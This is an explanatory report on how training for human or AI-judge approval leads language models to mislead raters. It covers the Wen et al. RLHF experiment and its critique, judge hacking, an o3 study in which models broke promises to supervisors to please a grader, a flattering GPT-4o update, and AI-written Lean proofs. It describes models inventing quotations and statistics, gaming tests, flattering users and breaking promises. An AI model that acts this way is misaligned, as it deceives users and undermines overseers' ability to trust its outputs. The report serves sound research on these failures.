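*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiment on whether training a model for approval leads human raters to accept more wrong answers. Other researchers later found serious problems in part of the experiment.

### Raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a passage, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), by choosing between two options and writing an argument for its choice. The wrong option was the most tempting one available. In the second, a model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had an average of 34 tests.

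Wen and colleagues started from two small open models, Llama-2-7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained to imitate people's verdicts on similar arguments and one trained on 38,716 comparisons made by users of Chatbot Arena (now Arena). They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had mostly tried two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and raters' verdicts (0.49).

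Thirty-five people from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, rated the answers to questions. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering rated the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, they judged outputs on 250 problems, some produced before training and some after, without knowing which model had produced them. No rater saw the same problem twice.

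| Task and reward | Change in approval | Error rate before | Error rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose under all three rewards, but correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues found that correctness fell by 1.8 points under the reward from Arena votes. The false positive rates cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of problems cannot explain the increase in those rates. After the model was trained on earlier verdicts, the raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

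Error rates rose for most raters, not only a few gullible ones. They rose for 71% and 76% of raters under the two question rewards, and for 90% of those who judged programs. Reduced effort does not explain the rise, since raters used the full three minutes on questions before and after training and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). Because only ten raters judged programs, the evidence for programs only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

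### How the outputs changed

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contained flaws that raters could spot. One rater noticed, for example, that an argument began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After training, the arguments defended the same option throughout. The model invented quotations both before and after training, but the later ones were more relevant. In one case, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree.

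The programs became harder to read after training. Incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more branching (higher cyclomatic complexity). Raters who could not follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, and training had favoured programs that pass simple tests. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the official tests, but its clear structure let a rater see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, yet it passed all three tests that the rater wrote.

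The trained model also avoided mistakes that raters look for first, such as code that might read past the end of a list. Avoiding these mistakes improves a program, but it also removed a quick sign of careless work that raters had used to find other errors.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness and had raters judge 160 of the problems. Accuracy went up, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the other rewards. The models' arguments on the questions were often unconvincing, because the reward did not depend on them, and raters frequently chose "unsure". Raters' confidence in their judgments of the programs became a better guide to correctness. Raters were therefore misled in the main experiment because wrong answers could earn the rewards, not because reinforcement learning always misleads them.

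Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the misleading programs with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar detector had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it under certain conditions. Wen and colleagues' detector did little better than guessing, possibly because the model had only learned to write programs that pass, and so had no internal record of its programs being wrong.

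### What the reward models could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment but ended up challenging it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models for the questions never received the passage, only the question, the two options and the argument. The models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

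The model that wrote the arguments lacked evidence too. The training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions. For about 86–88% of the questions, they did not. When they reran the training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. Choosing the same letter that often gives the right answer about half the time, whatever the reward, so the model had almost no chance to become more accurate.

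They then repeated the training with the Arena reward, but switched to the newer Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both the model and its reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

To test the effect of the missing passages, they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the model needed the passages to learn to answer correctly. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This result does not support Chandna and colleagues' claim that the missing information alone caused the pattern, because the newer model or the added reasoning was enough to remove it even without the passages.

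They also did not repeat the human part of the experiment, so nobody knows whether the more accurate model's remaining errors would fool raters more often. Even if they did, raters might accept fewer wrong answers overall. Suppose the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment with this reward, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Of every 100 answers, raters would accept about 24 wrong ones before training and 20 afterwards.

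Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of it posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may face the same problem. They also said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. Their critics answered that the original paper never mentioned this choice, and that judges in the earlier studies it followed had other information to check arguments against.

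The critics are right that this was not a standard training set-up. The raters who later judged the answers had the passage and three minutes to search it, so the reward was based on less information than the people it stood for had. The result shows what training can do when the reward does not depend on the truth, but it is little evidence of how often developers train models this way. It is still relevant to raters who do not understand a problem, because someone reading an argument in an unfamiliar field may also be able to judge only whether it sounds right.

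The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long and were cut off, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, which is another possible explanation for the loss of readability. But Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect on raters.

That result is limited because the reward was based on two easy tests rather than human approval, although the tests imitated how the raters worked. The model was also small, even for 2024. The raters were experienced programmers who might have found many of the errors if they had been given an hour, so the experiment mainly concerns people who lack time. Wen and colleagues suggested comparing raters of different ability as future work.

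*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports supporting evidence from other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a set of political questions, vague "weasel words" became about 10% more common, and true but misleading statements about 4% more common. Misleading language and satisfaction can therefore rise together, though this does not show that the language caused the higher ratings.

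### Better judges and models that follow their grader

Researchers can study the same process more cheaply by using AI judges instead of people. Wang (2026) did this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, a study of reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score without doing the intended task better. Wang trained two small models to solve school mathematics problems. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer, and the reward depended on how correct they rated the solution.

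In 12 combinations of model and judge, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than about four percentage points at any stage of training, and under weak judges it fell sharply. Yet the judges accepted more and more answers. In one accepted solution, every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. When Wang rewarded actual correctness instead of the judges' approval, the larger model's accuracy rose by about five points. The smaller model showed no clear gain, so poor judging alone does not explain its lack of progress.

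False positive rates rose more slowly for better judges. The judge best at telling right from wrong solutions started at about 16–22% and ended at about 50%, while the others ended between 76% and 99%. Size alone did not make a good judge, since judges of similar size from different developers gave very different results. Twelve combinations were too few to show whether the judge's own skill matters more than its advantage over the model it judges. This matters for human supervision because people's skill stays roughly constant while models improve.

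These experiments show that training produces answers a judge accepts, but not whether the model has learned to seek the judge's approval in general, which would affect its behaviour on new tasks. A model that seeks approval is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the judge rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capability-focused training run with no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's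 documents swapped the two preferences.

Each copy was then given a programming task that it could not finish without a certain tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. A copy of a late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had already been breaking the promise at a rate close to 87% before it read any of these documents, so the documents about finishing changed little, and the large effect came from those about honesty.

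Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader when the grader disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The model's choices changed much less when the disagreement did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at learning whatever the documents contained.

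Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a model was trained to please, but on three of four tasks the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers also had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably.

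The grader in this study was an automatic program, so the results do not show that models learn to please human raters. They do suggest how the effects of raters' mistakes could spread to new kinds of task. A model that has learned to work out what its grader will accept could look for whatever a new grader is likely to miss, while a model that has learned only which wrong answers get past its raters may behave well on the new task.

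### Training for solutions that people can check

One response is to reward solutions for being easy to check as well as correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, explored this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correctness. It became accurate, but its solutions grew long, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged these less accurately and more slowly than solutions the model wrote before the training. Rewarding only correctness therefore removes the incentive to mislead raters but does not keep solutions readable.

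The alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples with known answers.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns its reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns it for incorrect solutions that do so.

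The next round's verifier also trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones. Ideally, the game ends with two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of the game, these properties hold exactly when neither player can gain by changing its strategy, though real training only approximates them.

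Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool. People also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although no people took part in the training. By the end, people could judge these solutions as well as those from before the training, and many more of the solutions were correct. However, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that Kirchner and colleagues' model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

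The game also produces a model skilled at deception. In a pilot study, people caught fewer of the sneaky solutions from later rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study had design flaws. Developers could use such solutions to train raters or AI critics, but the same model plays both the helpful and sneaky roles, depending only on its instructions. The method also failed in their tests when the verifier was extremely small or as large as the prover.

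Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by using two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other, the translator, rewrites its solutions in a form that a small verifier can check. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Together the two models got 56.9% of the problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of Kirchner and colleagues' method. The solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge them better.

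A translation doesn't need to describe how the solver found its answer for a person to check it, because a proof can be valid even if the solver first guessed the result. If the translator leaves out a difficult step, however, the solution may become easier to read but harder to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning can be coherent line by line and still skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. It also notes that some researchers define legibility as whether a person can follow the text, while Kirchner and colleagues define it as whether a weaker judge can catch the errors. Catching errors matters more for a rater who doesn't understand the problem, because an explanation of a wrong answer can be very easy to follow.

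The training needs problems with known answers, and its human judges had little time but had learned the mathematics at school. It would help with harder subjects only if models kept writing checkable solutions to problems without known answers, and if a small AI verifier struggled with the same things as a person who lacks the relevant knowledge. Training models through debate, which also gives raters something easier to judge, depends on similar assumptions.

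### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure in a deployed product was an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on April 28. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

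The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

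This fits the bias that Shapira and colleagues analysed, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The update combined several changes, including changes to the model's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the ratings. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

The same preferences also helped the update pass its final tests. OpenAI gave it to a small group of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users, and the results suggested that people liked it. OpenAI's automatic tests looked good too, but none of those used to decide on launches measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

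Users knew whether they liked an answer, but they rated it soon after reading it, when they could tell that it was encouraging but not whether acting on it would turn out badly. Advice is therefore similar to a credence good, even for someone who knows their own situation better than any expert does.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery and promising to treat behaviour problems as grounds for delaying a release, even when user ratings are good. It also decided to give more weight to its testers' impressions, which had been vague and hard to defend when the numbers were good, but were the only part of the process that pointed to the problem.

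### Preference leaderboards

On Arena's public leaderboard, users ask their own questions and vote without knowing which two models are answering. The site applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the models instead of to single answers, so each model's score reflects how often it beats the others. Wen and colleagues object that the voters are anonymous and untrained and may spend only a minute on a comparison. They conclude that a model can climb such a ranking by becoming more convincing.

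A ranking can still be right when most votes contain little information. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and another 60%. When only one of the two answers is right, voters notice a fifth of the time, and otherwise they choose at random. The better model will win about 53% of the votes, and thousands of votes are enough to establish that it is ahead. But the lead is so small that the weaker model would rank first if a more attractive style raised its share of the vote by four percentage points.

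In 2024 Arena's operators began correcting scores for style. They added terms to the formula for differences in the answers' length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type. The calculation estimates how much each feature attracts votes in general and removes that amount from each model's score. For example, a model that wins 60% of its votes has an advantage of 0.41 on the formula's scale. If its answers are longer, and the extra length is usually worth 0.25, its corrected advantage is 0.16, which corresponds to winning 54% of the votes.

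The correction covers only features that a program can count, so it would not detect an invented quotation or a confident tone, or distinguish a consistent argument for a wrong answer from a consistent argument for a right one. It may also remove too much, because some answers are longer for good reason. The leap-year function with the exceptions for centuries is longer than the one without them, and a correction for length would cancel part of any credit that voters gave the longer function for being right.

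In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who run the site, compared users' votes with the judgement of graduate students who checked the facts in a sample of answers before choosing between them. Users agreed with these experts on 72% to 83% of the comparisons, and the experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. By that measure, votes were a reasonable substitute for expert opinion on everyday questions.

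These figures are weaker evidence today because several of the comparisons paired a strong model with a much weaker one, whose errors were probably easier to notice than those that separate two leading models now. Visitors also chose the questions, and few of them ask questions that take an expert an hour to check. Agreement on everyday questions therefore gives little reason to trust votes on a difficult proof or a large program.

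Developers also respond to the ranking. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it cited a second place on Arena that had been earned by an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd. Voters did prefer the experimental version's answers, but anyone who took second place as a sign of general ability would have been misled about the model they could use.

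### When taste is the target

Many requests have no hidden right answer. If someone asks for a wedding toast and prefers one draft to another, an expert has little to correct. The person's preference is close to being the ground truth, and votes measure it directly. Votes can also capture qualities nobody knows how to define, such as warmth or good timing, which an automatic check would miss.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Right in the Right Way* that if models are rewarded only for what a program can check, and not for raters' approval, training neglects style and structure and leads to unnatural, repetitive answers. To fix this, they use examples of human writing instead of raters' votes. A second model learns to tell human work from the main model's output, and the main model is rewarded both for correct answers and for output that is hard to tell from human work. In story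 writing, the results won more comparisons and were more varied. In bug fixing, the model made smaller changes to the code without losing accuracy.

Examples have an advantage over votes because they show what people produce when they take their time, whereas votes can reward whatever appeals at first glance. But a model that imitates people will also pick up their bad habits, and human examples cannot show that readers would prefer something new. Damani and colleagues themselves used comparisons to find out whether the stories had improved.

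Even for matters of taste, it matters whose preference is collected and when. A paid rater's favourite wedding toast may not be the one the couple would choose. Users who enjoyed the flattering GPT-4o might have preferred a more candid model if asked a month later. Asking the people the answer is for, and asking them again after they have used it, can reduce both problems.

Most answers involve both preference and fact. A rater who prefers one reply about medicine to another may be responding to its tone, which is largely a matter of taste, or to the dose it gives, which is a matter of fact, and a single vote cannot show which. Developers can separate the two by first removing answers that fail an independent check, then asking for preferences only among the rest. For example, two programs that meet the full requirement may still differ in how pleasant they are to read, and the people who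 will maintain the code are well placed to judge that.

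## AI-written proofs that few people can follow

Removing wrong answers before asking for preferences requires a reliable independent check, and mathematics has the strongest one because a computer can check a proof step by step. In 2026, AI systems began to write proofs of famous theorems that a computer can check but few people, if any, can follow. Mathematicians have therefore had to decide whether to accept a proof as correct before anyone understands it.

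### How a proof checker works

Most of these proofs use Lean, a programming language for writing exact definitions, statements and proofs. It is the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). A user first writes a statement, such as "if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n", and then a proof, usually as a list of commands. Lean expands the commands into a chain of tiny steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic. The kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows and the chain ends at exactly the statement the user wrote. It would reject an argument that instead proves the converse, "if 3 divides n, then 3 divides n²", which can fool a reader who checks only the algebra.

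Lean's kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. This matters because training an AI system for human approval can lead it to wrong answers that people accept. A system that searches for a false proof the kernel will accept can succeed only if the kernel has a bug. Users can leave gaps in a proof with the word "sorry" or add assumptions of their own, but Lean can list everything a theorem assumes.

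For most of Lean's history, people translated written proofs into code by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and was about 500,000 lines long. AI systems now do this translation. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days and was 13 million lines long.

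### Whether the statement is the right one

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains how to assess such code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He recommends four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, without changing any definitions along the way?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

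Software can do most of the work on the last three. The first needs a person who understands the problem.

Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, though Lean accepts it as well-formed. Anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake, because no proof exists.

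A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a programmer defines a leap year as any year divisible by 4, then proves that the short leap-year function identifies leap years correctly. The kernel would accept the proof, because the function does satisfy that definition. A rater who doesn't know that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400 would see nothing wrong with the definition or the function. With a formal proof, the rater therefore has to judge the requirement instead of the solution.

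That is a great improvement when the requirement is short. One of OpenAI's results in October has a formal statement of nine lines. By contrast, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions when Buzzard wrote about it. The length depends largely on whether the definitions are already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Mathlib contains over 100,000 definitions, and human experts check what is added.

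### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

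About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result.

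That leaves roughly 250 theorems whose code does state the main result. On November 12, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet checked many of them against all four of his questions, though he had no reason to expect any to fail. A result that passes all four is proved, even if nobody has read the paper.

The other manuscripts depend on their written arguments. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Within a day, the company withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). None of the three had Lean code. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.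 These counts are minimums because they include only errors found in the first four days.

### A human proof that contained errors

Finite groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are their building blocks, much as primes are for whole numbers. About 100 mathematicians spent several decades classifying all the finite simple groups, in a proof of roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. On October 26, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of this classification. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce the proof's 43.1 million lines, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

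The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, describe a flaw in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which their proof establishes in a different way. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, calls it a key theorem in the classification and notes that it is true although its proof was wrong. The flawed argument had been published even though mathematicians could read it.

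Axiom has proved the theorem that its code states. But that statement is hard to read because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI system wrote. They include the definitions of all 26 sporadic groups, the exceptions that belong to no family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that they are right.

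This is good evidence that no definition describes the wrong group in place of the right one. If one did, the right group would be missing from the list, so the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false and could not be proved. But if a definition were loose enough to let in extra groups, the claim would still be true, only weaker. To catch that, someone who knows the groups would have to read the definition.

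### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function whose position was in doubt lie on a single line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. It consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading the code at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

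The proof is correct. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions and certified the proof. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement, and dozens of people compiled the code. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the result. One took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

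Using several checkers protects against a bug in any one of them, and Lean's kernel has had such a bug. It does not protect against a flaw in the logic they all share. Two of the checkers each address this risk with a formal proof that the checker cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that on the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a proof for human readers, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that readers had found problems in it with the help of AI models. Nobody had confirmed or repaired these problems yet, so after months of expert reading the draft's status was less certain than that of Alpöge's proof after one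 day.

People have begun to work out how Alpöge's proof goes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and summarises it in three steps. The first bounds certain sums over the primes from one side. The second uses the bound to show that no zeros lie to the right of the critical line. The third uses a symmetry to rule out zeros to the left. Most of the difficulty is in the first step. A reader can learn roughly how the proof proceeds from this outline but would still be far from understanding why the bound holds.

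### A checked proof and the paper beside it

A Lean check may not cover the written explanation of a proof, though many people will assume that it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, a study of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI proved that a solution can break down in a finite time when a suitable force acts on the fluid, and published both a paper and a Lean proof.

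An AI system typically produces such a Lean proof by revising its translation of the written argument until Lean's kernel accepts it. The kernel does not compare the translation with the written argument. If the written argument contains an error, the system can get a proof accepted only by departing from that argument.

In a small demonstration, the researchers gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative when x is 0. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who checked only that the code compiled would have concluded that the original argument was right.

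The differences in the Navier–Stokes proof are subtler. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. For another estimate, the Lean proof uses a different method and reaches a different bound.

Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean check shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. But the check does not cover every intermediate step in the paper, so a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma still has to verify its written proof.

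The researchers also asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to look for discrepancies in the two passages. Each time, it found them and pointed to the relevant lines of code in a little over three minutes. This resembles Christiano's plan, in which an AI system finds a fault and a person confirms it, although the researchers had told the model where to look. They describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming.

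They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is, in general, even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. As with halting, this result is about handling every possible case, so an author who writes clearly can still make a particular translation much easier to check. Alpöge's proof avoids the problem because it has no full written version to compare with the code, but this also leaves readers with no explanation to learn from.

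### Whether people need to understand a proof

Computer scientists argued about proofs that few people can follow long before AI could write them. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis (1979) wrote in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. They read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which tends to expose mistakes. De Millo and colleagues thought that formal proofs about programs would be too long and dull to go through this process. They also pointed out that the step from an informal requirement to a formal one must be informal.

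Their second point still holds, since people have to judge whether a statement is the right one. Their first point is weaker now, because the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in a proof that nobody could have read. A social process was still involved, but people had applied it to the checkers and Mathlib's definitions.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that an AI-written proof that few people can follow lacks something essential. Mathematicians can, in principle, work through a traditional proof themselves, so they don't have to take anyone's word that the theorem is true. A traditional proof also contains ideas that they can discuss and use. De Toffoli and Duede would reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can understand and share. Their objection is about what a proof should provide, and it gives no reason to doubt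 the Riemann hypothesis.

The classification of finite simple groups weakens the contrast they draw. Hardly anyone could have checked its 15,000-page proof alone, so most mathematicians already took the theorem on trust. The other argument, that proofs should pass on ideas, does not depend on how reliable the old proofs were.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, takes a milder view in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He borrows an account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who gives way only when the argument leaves no choice. Lean can do the sceptic's job, but people learn from doing it themselves. For example, someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will soon be convinced that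 it cannot and have a better feel for why.

Friedman is right that accepting a certificate involves trust, but this authority does well on the tests Goldman suggested novices use. Its record is public, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. Agreement among the independent checkers also counts as evidence, because each could have rejected the proof when the others accepted it.

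On September 11, 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but they see solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proxy used to work well because a person who solved a famous problem normally had to understand something new. It works less well once a system can produce the solution without passing on the understanding, much as raters' approval becomes a worse guide to correctness once a model trains on it.

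Others welcome certified results even before anyone can explain them. Hales values mathematics above all for its reliability in support of science and civilisation. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard writes that he is extremely excited about the future of the field, though he acknowledges that many of his colleagues are upset. Such results are also useful in practice. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Those theorems now hold without the assumption, and people can use them without understanding Alpöge's proof.

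In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but oppose calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They think a poorly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

The two sides mostly agree about which theorems are true but disagree about how much a true theorem is worth without an explanation. Its worth depends partly on how soon an explanation follows. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof to take years. If new proofs arrive faster than people can understand them, mathematicians will increasingly rely on results that none of them can explain.

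### Testing the authors

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to test whether authors understand their own papers. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The experimental rules for 2027 require a video with each submission in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

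A video is a fairly weak test, because an author can rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, and nobody can interrupt with a question. A live interview would be harder to fake but would take far more time. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as earlier editions received, and a half-hour interview for each would take more than 800 hours in total. Publishing the authors' names may help more, since authors who cannot answer questions about their work risk their reputations.

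The video tests whether a proof is understood, while a proof checker tests whether it is correct. A fluent author can explain a wrong proof well, and Alpöge's proof is correct although nobody could yet explain all of it. A conference that wants papers to be both correct and understood needs both tests.

### Importance, insight and simplicity

Once people have confirmed that a formal statement is the right one, a proof checker can determine whether a proof of it is valid, but not how much the theorem matters. In October, OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues called the result's significance unprecedented if true, but suggested that it had little originality and no practical use. Alpöge's proof made the result a special case 45 days later. The theorem is still true, but much of its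 importance now depends on whether mathematicians can learn something from its method that they cannot learn from the later proof.

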